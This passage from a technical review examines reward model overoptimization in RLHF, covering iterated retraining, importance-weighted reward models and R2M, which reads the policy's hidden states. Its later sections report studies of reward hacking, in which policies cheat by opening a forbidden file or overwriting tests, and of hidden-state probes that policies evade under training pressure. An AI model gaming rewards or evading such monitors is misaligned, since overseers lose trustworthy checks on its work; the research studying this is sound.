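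k × (d/k) × (α_RL − β_RL log(d/k)) = d (α_RL − β_RL log d + β_RL log k)

This adds β_RL d log k compared with a single round over the same distance. For a given d, going from one round to two adds 0.69 β_RL d, going to three adds another 0.41 β_RL d, and going to four adds another 0.29 β_RL d.

The peak also moves. The slope of the new formula is α_RL − β_RL − β_RL log d + β_RL log k, which is zero at

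d = k exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1)

This is k times the peak distance for one round, and the gold reward there is k times as high. Each round then covers the distance at which a single run would peak. According to the formula, the best plan is to train until quality peaks, retrain the reward model and train to the next peak.

The prediction assumes that α_RL and β_RL are the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. The second assumption has some support, because in runs without a KL penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Gao and colleagues warn that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. Because log k grows without limit, the formula predicts unlimited quality for a fixed d if it is divided into enough tiny rounds. But tiny rounds rely on the formula near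 d = 0, where it probably fails.

The length example shows how the other assumption can fail. A single round that ends at 100 words raises the mean true reward from 0.63 to 0.99. With constant coefficients, two rounds would double this gain and reach 1.35, but no policy with the same spread of lengths can exceed 0.99, because the benefit of extra length falls to zero as the policy approaches 100 words.

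### Refitting at 160 words

Suppose the policy has gone past the best length and now averages 160 words. If people compare its responses and developers refit the line to those comparisons alone, the slope is 2 − 2 × 1.6 = −1.2 instead of 1.2. The reward model now gives shorter responses higher scores, which is right at this length. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, about 560 new comparisons will put the fitted slope two standard errors below zero.

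What happens next depends on the size of the step. Let the KL penalty measure distance from the policy at the start of each round. A policy with mean length m, in hundreds of words, then moves to

m + 0.02 (1 − m)/β

With a penalty weight of 0.05, successive rounds give mean lengths of 40, 64, 78 and 87 words, and the mean approaches 100. With a weight of 0.01, the mean alternates between 40 and 160 indefinitely. Each reward model is accurate for the policy that supplied its data but becomes inaccurate once the policy is trained against it.

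Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, connect this problem to performative prediction, the theory of models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. There, a reward model is stable if developers can train a policy on it, refit it to the policy's responses and get the same reward model. In the length example, the flat line fitted at 100 words is stable. Repeated refitting reliably leads to a stable reward model only under certain conditions. For instance, a small change in the reward model must change the policy's responses only slightly. Wolf and colleagues note that training with PPO does not generally meet this condition.

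### Overoptimization over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues also measured the effects of repeated rounds. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and most of the proxy reward models 70 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model selected the better answer in each pair, and a newly trained reward model provided the reward for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

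The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at such divergences, provided each round's policy started again from the SFT model. Most versions improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in all of them. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores also moved apart at high KL divergence, which the averages partly hid.

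Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. A mixed sample the same size as the newest set worked slightly better than the newest set alone. These results help distinguish the two causes of error. If a reward model's score is a straight-line function of length, pooling equal numbers of comparisons from 40 and 160 words gives a slope of zero, which is wrong for both policies. If the function is a curve, the pooled data determine its shape far better than either set does alone. The success of pooling suggests that these reward models were more like the curve, although part of the benefit came from having more data.

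Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. This discards what the policy has learned but keeps the comparisons collected from it. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized early and did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the policy's weights from before and after the previous round gave steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

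These results do not settle whether Gao and colleagues' prediction is right. The prediction assumes that each round continues from the last, but the best version here started over each round. In the version that continued, the policies were already well past their peak before the first retraining. The experiment shows that retraining the reward model can come too late to save a policy. The experiment was small, yet each run of four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor, even with no human annotators to wait for.

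### New responses without new human labels

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, tried to avoid the cost of new human comparisons. Their method, reward learning on policy (RLP), begins with an ordinary RLHF run. It then retrains the reward model on the original human comparisons together with the trained policy's responses, and trains a new policy from the SFT model.

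One version, RLP-SPG, generates synthetic comparisons. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and a separate language model groups those that mean the same. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, the method marks its highest-scoring member as preferred and a random response from another group as rejected. Otherwise it skips the prompt. The idea is that the answer a model gives most often is probably right. This is plausible for a request for synonyms of "tenacious", where the largest group held 70 per cent of the responses. For a question about what to add to a fruit salad, the largest group held only 20 per cent, so the method skipped the prompt. Developers now mainly use RLHF for open-ended prompts like this one, and for them the method often adds nothing.

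The other version, RLP-UML, uses no synthetic labels. It adds a term to the reward model's loss that trains the encoder to represent two responses to the same prompt similarly, on the assumption that what they share is relevant and the rest is superficial. This is an odd aim for a reward model, which has to tell apart responses to the same prompt. The method also keeps the loss on human comparisons, and only that loss preserves the differences that matter.

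Both versions did slightly better than PPO. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaFarm, a simulated annotator preferred PPO's responses to those of a fixed OpenAI model 46.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.1 for RLP-UML and 50.2 for RLP-SPG. With human labels and human judges, the figures were 55.1 for PPO, 56.5 for RLP-UML and 57.4 for RLP-SPG. These differences are about as large as their standard error, though RLP-SPG also beat PPO on two smaller tests.

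The synthetic labels agreed with the simulated annotator only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 56 per cent for the old reward model's own choice between two responses. The preferred responses were also longer than the rejected ones, at 510 characters against 449. This could make matters worse in the length example, where the old reward model still scores longer responses higher at 160 words. Comparisons based on its scores would therefore support the slope of 1.2 when the right one is −1.2. Researchers can see what the policy now writes by collecting new responses, but somebody has to judge those responses to find out whether people like them.

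### Reweighting the old comparisons

The old human comparisons also contain some information about the current policy, because the starting policy occasionally wrote the kind of response that the current policy writes often. Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), gives more weight to comparisons that include such responses, and it needs no new responses or labels.

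It uses importance weighting, a standard way to make data from one distribution stand in for data from another. The aim is a reward model with the smallest average loss on pairs of responses from the current policy π. In that average, a prompt x with responses y_1 and y_2 and a given human choice counts in proportion to

P(x) π(y_1 | x) π(y_2 | x) P(choice | x, y_1, y_2)

In the old data, the same comparison turns up in proportion to the same product with π_ref in place of π. The probabilities of the prompt and of the human choice don't depend on the policy, so they cancel when one product is divided by the other. What remains is the weight

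w = [π(y_1 | x) π(y_2 | x)] / [π_ref(y_1 | x) π_ref(y_2 | x)]

and the loss on each old comparison becomes

weighted loss = −w log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. The derivation requires that the starting policy could have written anything the current one writes, which holds for language models because they give every text a nonzero probability. Developers must also know how likely each response was under the policy that wrote it, which rules out comparisons collected from unknown models.

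The weights make the estimate consistent, meaning that it approaches the right value as the data grow. With exact weights, enough comparisons from the starting policy would give a slope of −1.2, the correct value at 160 words, instead of 1.2. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model's excess loss on the current policy's responses goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows, provided the weights have an upper limit W. Their bound on this loss is proportional to W, so the guarantee is weak when the weights are large. They don't claim that the correction is enough for RLHF to find the best policy.

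### How many comparisons remain useful

Large weights are a problem because a few comparisons then decide the result. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For two normal distributions with the same spread and means z standard deviations apart, the importance weights average 1 and their squares average exp(z²). A set of n scored responses is therefore worth only n/exp(z²) unweighted responses. A comparison contains two responses, whose weights multiply, so n comparisons are worth only n/exp(2z²) unweighted comparisons.

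| Current mean length in words | Standard deviations from 40 words | Effective number of scored responses | Effective number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | n/2.7 | n/7.4 |
| 60 | 2 | n/55 | n/3,000 |
| 70 | 3 | n/8,100 | n/66 million |

If the new policy's mean length is 70 words, importance weighting would take about 37 billion old comparisons to match 560 new ones. A mean of 160 words is 12 standard deviations from the old mean, and no dataset could be large enough to make up for that. Importance weighting works best when the policy has hardly changed, which is also when the reward model requires the least correction.

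Ackermann and colleagues limit the problem in two ways. They replace the denominator of the weight with a mixture of 90 per cent old policy and 10 per cent new, so no weight can exceed 10. They then raise the result to the power 0.001, which makes the weights nearly equal. This keeps almost the whole sample but introduces some bias.

Together, the two steps seem to remove most of the correction. After both, no comparison can have a weight above 1.0023, and even a pair of responses that the policy has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to write keeps a weight of about 0.90. In the length example, raising the weights to the power 0.001 corrects for only one thousandth of the policy's shift, from 40 words to 40.12 instead of 160. The fitted slope would be 1.198, almost the same as without any correction. Ackermann and colleagues defend the small exponent as roughly an average over the tokens of a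 response. For their chatbot responses of 106 tokens, that average would mean an exponent nearer 0.01, which did equally well in one of their tests.

### OCRM on summaries and chatbot prompts

The weights did not need flattening in a small demonstration that used two-dimensional actions instead of text. The starting policy spread its actions widely, so the old data covered most of the actions the policy could later take. Ordinary PPO stalled, while OCRM came close to the best policy in three rounds.

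For the language experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses. OCRM alternated between training the policy on 100,000 samples and retraining the reward model. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to reference responses. The largest policy used GRPO, a close relative of Dr.GRPO, instead of PPO. The researchers reconstructed RLP-SPG themselves because they could not find public code.

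| Task and policy | SFT | DPO | PPO or GRPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM, one retraining | OCRM, two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | – | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | – | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
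| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 60.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

With two retrainings, OCRM beat every other method in all six settings, by a wide margin on summaries and a small one on chatbot prompts. Only the first row is an average over several seeds. RLP-SPG did worse than PPO in three of its four settings. In a further test on summaries, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, the win rate was 57.0 per cent with PPO and 70.4 per cent with OCRM.

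However, most of the improvement may come from OCRM's change to the KL penalty rather than from the weights. After each retraining, the penalty measures distance from the current policy instead of the SFT policy, because the new reward model should be accurate there. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, PPO won 59.6 per cent of the time. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7, so about two thirds of the gain came without any change to the reward model. The remaining four points came with the retrained reward models, but the researchers did not test retraining with equal weights. Since the weights were nearly equal anyway, the extra gain could plausibly have come from adding a second reward model with a different random seed, as in an ensemble.

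### Updating the reward model alongside the policy

Later methods update the reward model much more often. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates it at every training step, using mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's response. At each step, the policy writes several responses to each problem and learns from the reward model's scores. A program then picks a response it can confirm is correct, and another language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model trains on this pair.

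The program would make a poor reward by itself, because it recognised only 63 per cent of correct responses in a preliminary test. But 96 per cent of the responses it accepted were correct, which makes it a good source of positive examples. Cooper raised average accuracy by 0.54 per cent with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters and, according to Hong and colleagues, reduced reward hacking. But the negative examples come from the other language model, so if the policy finds a wrong answer that the reward model overrates, that answer never enters the training data. The method also needs answers that a program can check, which open-ended conversation doesn't provide.

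For human preferences, frequent updates still require new labels, so researchers try to learn more from each one. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) explains that collecting data during training can help because a fixed dataset limits learning to the responses it covers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update both the reward model and the policy as choices arrive. Their reward model also estimates its own uncertainty, which they use to find informative comparisons. With Google's Gemma models and fewer than 20,000 labels, their algorithm matched conventional RLHF with 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, they expect the advantage to grow, with a million labels matching a billion in conventional RLHF. The tenfold saving comes from the whole algorithm, including a change to how the policy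 learns, so it doesn't measure the value of frequent updates alone.

### The cost of keeping up

All these reward models read only text, but retraining lets them keep up with changes in the policy. In the length example, refitting at 160 words reverses the reward model's preference between the same two responses. Huang and colleagues criticize earlier methods for failing to keep up efficiently. Since retrained reward models do keep up, that criticism can apply only to their efficiency.

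The methods differ greatly in the time and data each update requires. Bai and colleagues needed thousands of human comparisons and about a week for each update. In OCRM, each retraining took 52 minutes on eight A100 processors, including ten minutes to compute the weights, and two retrainings lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes (19 per cent). More frequent retraining made the results worse, probably because PPO's value function has to be learned again after every change of reward. The reward model therefore stays fixed for long stretches between updates. R2M is meant to shorten these stretches by updating only part of the reward model.

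## 2026: a reward model that reads the policy's hidden states

R2M, which Huang and colleagues published in January 2026 and presented at ICML that year, makes two changes to ordinary RLHF. It updates a small part of the reward model at every training step, and it gives the reward model a second input, the hidden states that the current policy computes for the prompt and response. Unlike an ordinary reward model, R2M can give the same response different scores at different training steps, because the policy's hidden states for that response change during training.

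### What the policy's hidden states reveal

Huang and colleagues based the design on several comparisons of hidden states. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They took 100 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with rated responses. For each prompt, they sorted responses from reinforcement learning by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They ran these responses through LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and averaged each one's last-layer vectors over its tokens. The similarity averaged 0.67 between two exploiting responses, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between an exploiting response and a normal one.

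Hidden states also reflected preferences. Among 100 preferred and 100 rejected responses from UltraFeedback, pairs with the same label had more similar hidden states than pairs with different labels, and the gap grew from layer 6 to layer 30. A separate reward model gave closer scores to pairs of responses with more similar hidden states.

An ordinary reward model might separate these groups too, since the responses differ in their text. In another test, the researchers ran the same responses through the policy at four points in its training, and the hidden states differed markedly from one point to the next. The hidden states therefore carry information about policy shift that the text can't show. But a change in them doesn't indicate whether quality has risen or fallen, so the reward model has to learn how to use that information.

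### From hidden states to a score

As the policy writes a response, the software saves its last-layer vectors for the tokens of the prompt and the response. Let S be the table of these vectors, with one row per token. The reward model encodes the text as before and produces its usual final vector h(x, y). A cross-attention module then uses this vector to draw information from S:

q = h(x, y) W_q, K = S W_k, V = S W_v

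ĥ = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V W_o

The four matrices W are learned, and d = 2,048 is the length of q. Each row of K belongs to one token, and its product with q measures how relevant that token is. The softmax turns these values into positive weights that add up to one. For three tokens with values 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The module averages the rows of V with these weights, and W_o converts the result to the length of the reward model's own vectors. These conversions allow the policy and the reward model to come from different model families.

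R2M then blends the old vector with the new one:

h_final = ω h(x, y) + (1 − ω) ĥ

ω = max( ½ + ½ cos(πt/T), Ω )

Here t is the training step and T the total number of steps. At the start ω is 1, so R2M begins as the ordinary reward model. The weight then falls to a minimum Ω, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.6 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.7 for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. It reaches that minimum after 44 per cent of the run for LLaMA and 37 per cent for Qwen, and stays there. The head is linear, so the score is the sum of a text part and a policy part:

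r(x, y, S) = ω w · h(x, y) + (1 − ω) w · ĥ

The text part always keeps a weight of at least 0.6. R2M thus adjusts a semantic-representation reward model instead of replacing it.

### Training pairs without new labels

The policy update works as usual. In most of the experiments it used RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average for the other responses to the same prompt, and kept a KL penalty. The policy trains on each batch of responses twice. On the second pass the software saves the hidden states again, which takes no extra computation because the policy already processes the responses for its own update.

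R2M then updates the cross-attention and the head. It keeps the encoder frozen, partly to save computation and partly because, as with AdvPO, Huang and colleagues consider the head the weaker part of a reward model. For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss, L_BT, to their scores.

Nobody judges these responses, so the pairs add no information about what people prefer. In the length example, suppose the policy averages 160 words and the reward model still has its slope of 1.2. Among eight responses to a prompt, the longest is typically about 28 words longer than the shortest and scores 0.34 points higher. The loss on this pair is 0.54, and training lowers the loss by widening the score gap, although people would more often prefer the shorter response. The reward model can still learn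 from the pairs how the policy's hidden states relate to its own ranking.

A second loss deals with a problem late in training, when the responses to a prompt become alike and the reward model gives them nearly equal scores. For a group of K responses, R2M standardizes the scores, turns them into probabilities and computes their entropy:

z_j = (r_j − mean) / (standard deviation)

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k)

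L_GRE = −Σ p_j log p_j

Entropy is high when the probabilities are nearly equal and low when one is close to 1. The total loss is 0.7 L_BT + 0.3 L_GRE.

As written, the entropy term can't directly widen the gaps between scores, though Huang and colleagues describe it that way. It uses standardized scores, so multiplying every gap by a thousand leaves the entropy unchanged. Instead, the term encourages the reward model to score one response above the rest, whether or not that response is better. With eight responses, the entropy is 1.06 when one scores above seven equal ones, 1.75 when four score high and four low, and 1.97 when one scores below seven equal ones.

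### Results on dialogue and summaries

For the dialogue task, Huang and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with 51,200 sampled responses in all. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, an open 8-billion-parameter model. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each response with one from a fixed model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on about a million responses, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with reference summaries.

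They compared R2M with several alternatives. In "offline retraining", they trained the whole reward model on UltraFeedback's preference labels before reinforcement learning. In "head-only updates", the reward model learned from its own scores at every step, as in R2M, but without the policy's hidden states. The last columns give win rates in per cent, and length is in characters.

| Training | LLaMA: average length | LLaMA: length-controlled | LLaMA: raw | Qwen: length-controlled | Summaries |
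|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1,899 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 15.5 | 42.3 |
| RLOO | 2,186 | 28.4 | 30.2 | 21.9 | 75.3 |
| Offline retraining | 2,172 | 30.5 | 32.2 | 22.8 | 67.3 |
| Head-only updates | 2,150 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 23.2 | 66.9 |
| R2M, never updated | 2,366 | 24.4 | 27.4 | 15.8 | 50.6 |
| R2M with noise | 2,276 | 25.4 | 26.4 | – | – |
| R2M, entropy loss only | 2,116 | 31.5 | 35.7 | – | – |
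| R2M, Bradley-Terry loss only | 2,191 | 32.3 | 36.2 | – | – |
| R2M | 2,011 | 34.5 | 38.2 | 24.8 | 81.6 |

R2M had the highest win rate in every column. With GRPO in place of RLOO, it raised LLaMA's length-controlled win rate from 29.5 to 35.6 per cent and the summarization win rate from 75.2 to 81.0 per cent. It also reduced growth in response length, a familiar kind of exploitation. LLaMA's responses grew by 15 per cent under RLOO and 6 per cent under R2M, while Qwen's grew by 43 per cent under RLOO and still grew by 31 per cent under R2M.

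The hidden states help only when the cross-attention is trained. When Huang and colleagues left the cross-attention at its starting values, R2M did worse than plain RLOO on every task. It did about as badly when they replaced the hidden states with random noise of the same mean and variance. An untrained module therefore appears to add little except noise to the reward.

Head-only updates, which don't use the policy's hidden states, raised LLaMA's length-controlled win rate by 2.6 points over RLOO, compared with 6.1 for R2M. The other 3.5 points came with the cross-attention and the hidden states together. On summaries, head-only updates lowered the win rate by 8.4 points while R2M raised it by 6.3, so self-labelled pairs are clearly not enough by themselves. Each of R2M's two losses also improved on RLOO when used alone, which is surprising for the entropy term because it doesn't compare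 a preferred response with a rejected one.

The reward model itself became more accurate. On 1,024 held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, the Skywork model agreed with the preference label 72.3 per cent of the time. Adding the untrained cross-attention lowered this to 68.3 per cent with Qwen's hidden states and 69.2 per cent with LLaMA's. After reinforcement learning, agreement rose to 77.4 and 78.6 per cent respectively. Both gains over the original model exceed three standard errors, though the test used responses from the dataset, not from the trained policies. Huang and colleagues also prove that the upper bound on R2M's error is lower than that of an ordinary reward model, under assumptions about how well the hidden states align with human preferences.

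Policies trained with R2M moved further from the reference policy than those trained with RLOO alone. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality eventually fell as the policy moved further away, but the R2M policies had higher win rates. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy found fewer errors to exploit.

### Memory and running time

Huang and colleagues measured peak memory and total running time for RLOO with and without R2M, and describe the extra memory and time as negligible. They also compared R2M's update with an update of the whole reward model. For that test, they had to switch off the policy's training computations to avoid running out of memory.

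In the LLaMA experiments, both models use vectors with 4,096 entries, so the four cross-attention matrices contain about 34 million parameters, or 0.4 per cent of the reward model's total. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter they update, which is roughly half a gigabyte for R2M and 128 gigabytes for the full reward model. Saving the policy's hidden states takes about 2 gigabytes per step if all 512 responses reach the limit of 512 tokens, plus some memory for the prompts. Because the encoder is frozen and the text doesn't change, the software can also reuse h(x, y) when it updates the head.

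R2M can update at every step because its updates are small and need no human labeling. Without new labels, the updates also add no new evidence about human preferences.

### Earlier rewards based on hidden states

R2M was not the first method to compute a reward from the hidden states of the model that writes the text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, dispensed with the text altogether. Their reward model, SWIFT, takes the hidden states from all layers for each token t, joined into one long vector s_t, and computes two numbers from it:

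token reward: r_t = v · s_t + c

token weight: g_t = σ(u · s_t + b)

The score of a solution is the weighted average Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t. For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has only about 270,000 parameters. Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 problems per dataset, with eight solutions per problem, each labeled correct or incorrect.

On the MATH dataset, Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.2 per cent of problems with a single attempt. Using SWIFT to select from 64 attempts raised this to 62.6 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent for the best of six open reward models that read text. One of the text models reached only 50.2 per cent even after further training on the same kind of data, so familiarity with the problems doesn't fully explain SWIFT's advantage. A model's hidden states evidently contain information about correctness that is hard to recover from the text. But the model that wrote the solutions stayed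 fixed, so the experiment didn't involve policy shift, and the labels came from known answers.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already used hidden states during RLHF in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, a year before R2M. They define the energy of a hidden vector as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, written ‖·‖₁. The energy loss of the policy's final layer is the energy of its input minus that of its output, averaged over the tokens of a response:

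ΔE = ‖input‖₁ − ‖output‖₁

Miao and colleagues found that energy loss rose throughout PPO training in all the models they tested, and rose most for responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers the limit on how much information a response can contain about its prompt. This is consistent with a policy that repeats stock phrases regardless of the question.

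Their method, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r(x, y) − η |ΔE_SFT(x) − ΔE(x)|

Here η is a weight, and ΔE_SFT(x) is the SFT model's energy loss for the same prompt, which is computed once in advance. With Llama3-8B on AlpacaFarm prompts, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's response in 51 per cent of comparisons with PPO under a KL penalty, and PPO's in 20 per cent. Against a worst-case ensemble the figures were 45 and 23 per cent, and against WARM 53 and 19. Wang and colleagues consider the measure well suited to continuous monitoring because it needs only vectors the policy already computes.

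EPPO responds to changes in the current policy, but it reduces the policy's hidden states to a single number and compares that number with the SFT model's. Like the KL penalty, it measures how far the policy has moved in one respect and does not correct the reward model's errors. R2M uses the full vectors and changes the score itself, so it can correct more errors but can also more easily learn the wrong thing.

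Two methods from June 2026 use hidden states for other purposes. *Right Makes Might* gives correct solutions a higher reward when their hidden states resemble one another, so it needs a way to check the answers. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* refines how much each response counts in training by using the reward model's hidden states, not the policy's, and these depend only on the text.

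### Detecting exploitation while the policy writes

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used probes to detect exploitation, not to reward or penalize it. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary instructions and examples of reward hacking. They trained the probes on models fine-tuned entirely on one kind of example or the other, then also tested them on models fine-tuned on the mixtures.

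The researchers compared the probe's results with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. They measured agreement by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found and is 1 for a perfect detector. When 5 per cent of the training examples were reward hacks, the score was 0.91 for Falcon, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama. But the models had learned the behaviour from examples, and their training did not reward them for evading the probe.

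*hacktrace* (2026) describes a probe that also served as a penalty during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The probe used hidden states from two of the policy's layers, which the software saved while the policy wrote its code. Another probe, which read the finished files, needed an extra pass over an average of 445 tokens, about 43 per cent as many as the policy had generated. The first probe avoided an extra pass, as R2M does, by using hidden states from computations that have to happen anyway.

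### Hidden states from the current policy or from a frozen model

R2M's central assumption is that the current policy's hidden states are more useful than those of a fixed model. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have used both kinds. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims. Their method, RLFR, scores each correction with probes on the hidden states of the original model, frozen before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled the probes' training data. Scoring a correction with a probe was about 90 times cheaper than asking Gemini.

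The full system, which also monitored the policy's text for false claims and chose the best of 32 corrections, reduced false claims by 58 per cent. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the policy writing fewer false claims in the first place. The frozen model computes its hidden states from the policy's text, so RLFR's reward depends on text alone, like an ordinary reward model's. For a reward based on hidden states to track the policy, those states have to come from the current policy.

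In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to stop giving harmful answers. The reward came from a direction in the hidden states, computed as the average vector of harmful answers minus the average vector of safe ones. They compared two versions of this reward. One took the hidden states from the current policy and recomputed the direction after every update, while the other took them from a frozen copy of the original model.

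The reward worked about equally well with the current policy's hidden states and with a frozen model's. On held-out harmful prompts, the harmfulness score fell from about 0.72 to between 0.01 and 0.03 with either. On safe prompts that the researchers had not used to choose among training runs, Mistral answered 72 per cent with the current policy's hidden states and 67 per cent with the frozen model's. Llama answered 73 per cent with the current policy's and 81 per cent with the frozen model's. Each setting had only one run. A frozen model may also recognise harmfulness reliably in any text, which would leave little for up-to-date hidden states to add. The result still counts against the idea that a reward must draw on the current policy to keep working as the policy changes.

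Using the current policy's hidden states also creates a new risk, because the reward can rise when the policy represents text differently, even if the text stays the same. A text-only reward can rise only if the text changes. Fel and colleagues measured this risk in a number puzzle where the policy could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts in which the policy cheated rose from about 15 per cent to 100 per cent within ten updates. A penalty based on a probe of hidden states nearly eliminated cheating, whether those states came from the policy or from a larger frozen model.

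The probe's accuracy depended on how training used the penalty. When the training algorithm could adjust the policy's hidden states directly to lower the penalty, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98 to 57 per cent. When the algorithm treated the penalty as a fixed number, accuracy stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. R2M belongs to this second, safer kind, because RLOO uses its scores only as numbers.

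That protection is incomplete because the policy's hidden states still change whenever its weights do. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests. They used a probe's output only as an ordinary penalty and ran every setting ten times. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. The policy first found hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Later, its hidden states for the same text shifted, which lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

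Accuracy before training poorly predicted how well a probe or other monitor would work. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors with random mistakes. Even at 70 per cent accuracy, these matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate, because random mistakes give the policy no pattern to learn. A probe trained on examples from the same programming task did suppress hacking, but in runs with new random seeds the hidden states shifted by 0.32, at least as much as before.

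Unlike these fixed probes, R2M retrains its cross-attention at every step, so it can adapt when the policy's hidden states shift. But it learns from its own highest and lowest scores, so if a shift leads it to overrate a response, that response can become the preferred example in the next update.

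## Does the evidence support the 2026 charge against earlier methods?

Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that earlier remedies "primarily rely on surface semantic information" and fail to deal efficiently with the mismatch between reward model and policy that policy shift creates. They are making three claims: that earlier methods read only text, that these methods miss policy shift as a result, and that reading the policy's hidden states fixes the problem. The claims need separate tests because their method, R2M, could work well even if they were wrong about earlier methods.

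### What earlier methods use besides text

The R2M paper's review of earlier work covers ensembles and other uncertainty penalties, including AdvPO, along with retrained reward models and weight averaging. It also mentions methods that separate exploitable features such as length from the rest of the reward, reward models that write out their judgements, and answers that a program can check. It omits OCRM, EPPO and the KL penalty, although R2M's own training objective contains a KL penalty.

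The learned reward models in this review score a response from its text alone, so the claim is correct about their input. But a method can also use information about the policy outside the reward model. The KL penalty depends on the current policy's probabilities, and Ackermann and colleagues use the same probabilities in OCRM to reweight old comparisons. AdvPO chooses its pessimistic head from the average embedding of the policy's latest responses, and EPPO uses the policy's hidden states.

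In their appendix, Huang and colleagues say more narrowly that most earlier methods based on reward models do not use the "deeper semantic information from the policy model". This is a fair description of the methods they list, but it is a criticism only if that information is useful.

### Whether text is enough to reveal the shift

When a policy shifts, the responses it writes change, so the shift is visible in the text. Ensemble disagreement and AdvPO's uncertainty estimate both rose as the policy moved. A frozen text-only reward model can't change its score for a given response, but a perfect one would not need to. Huang and colleagues themselves define the true reward in their proofs as a function of only the prompt and the response.

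Information about the policy can help an imperfect reward model, as the length example shows. Suppose a straight-line reward model also receives the policy's mean length m, in hundreds of words, and can set its slope to a + bm. The best slope for each policy is 2 − 2m, so a = 2 and b = −2 would give a good reward model at every stage of training. But comparisons from the starting policy, where m is 0.4, establish only that a + 0.4b = 1.2. The values a = 1.2 and b = 0 fit them just as well, and they leave the slope at 1.2 however long the responses become. Knowing the policy's mean length isn't enough to choose between the two, so training also needs human judgements of responses from a second policy.

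### A theorem about upper limits

Huang and colleagues support their design with a theorem about the average gap between the score and the true reward on the current policy's responses:

R2M's error ≤ C √(1 − γ) + LΔ

ordinary reward model's error ≤ C + LΔ

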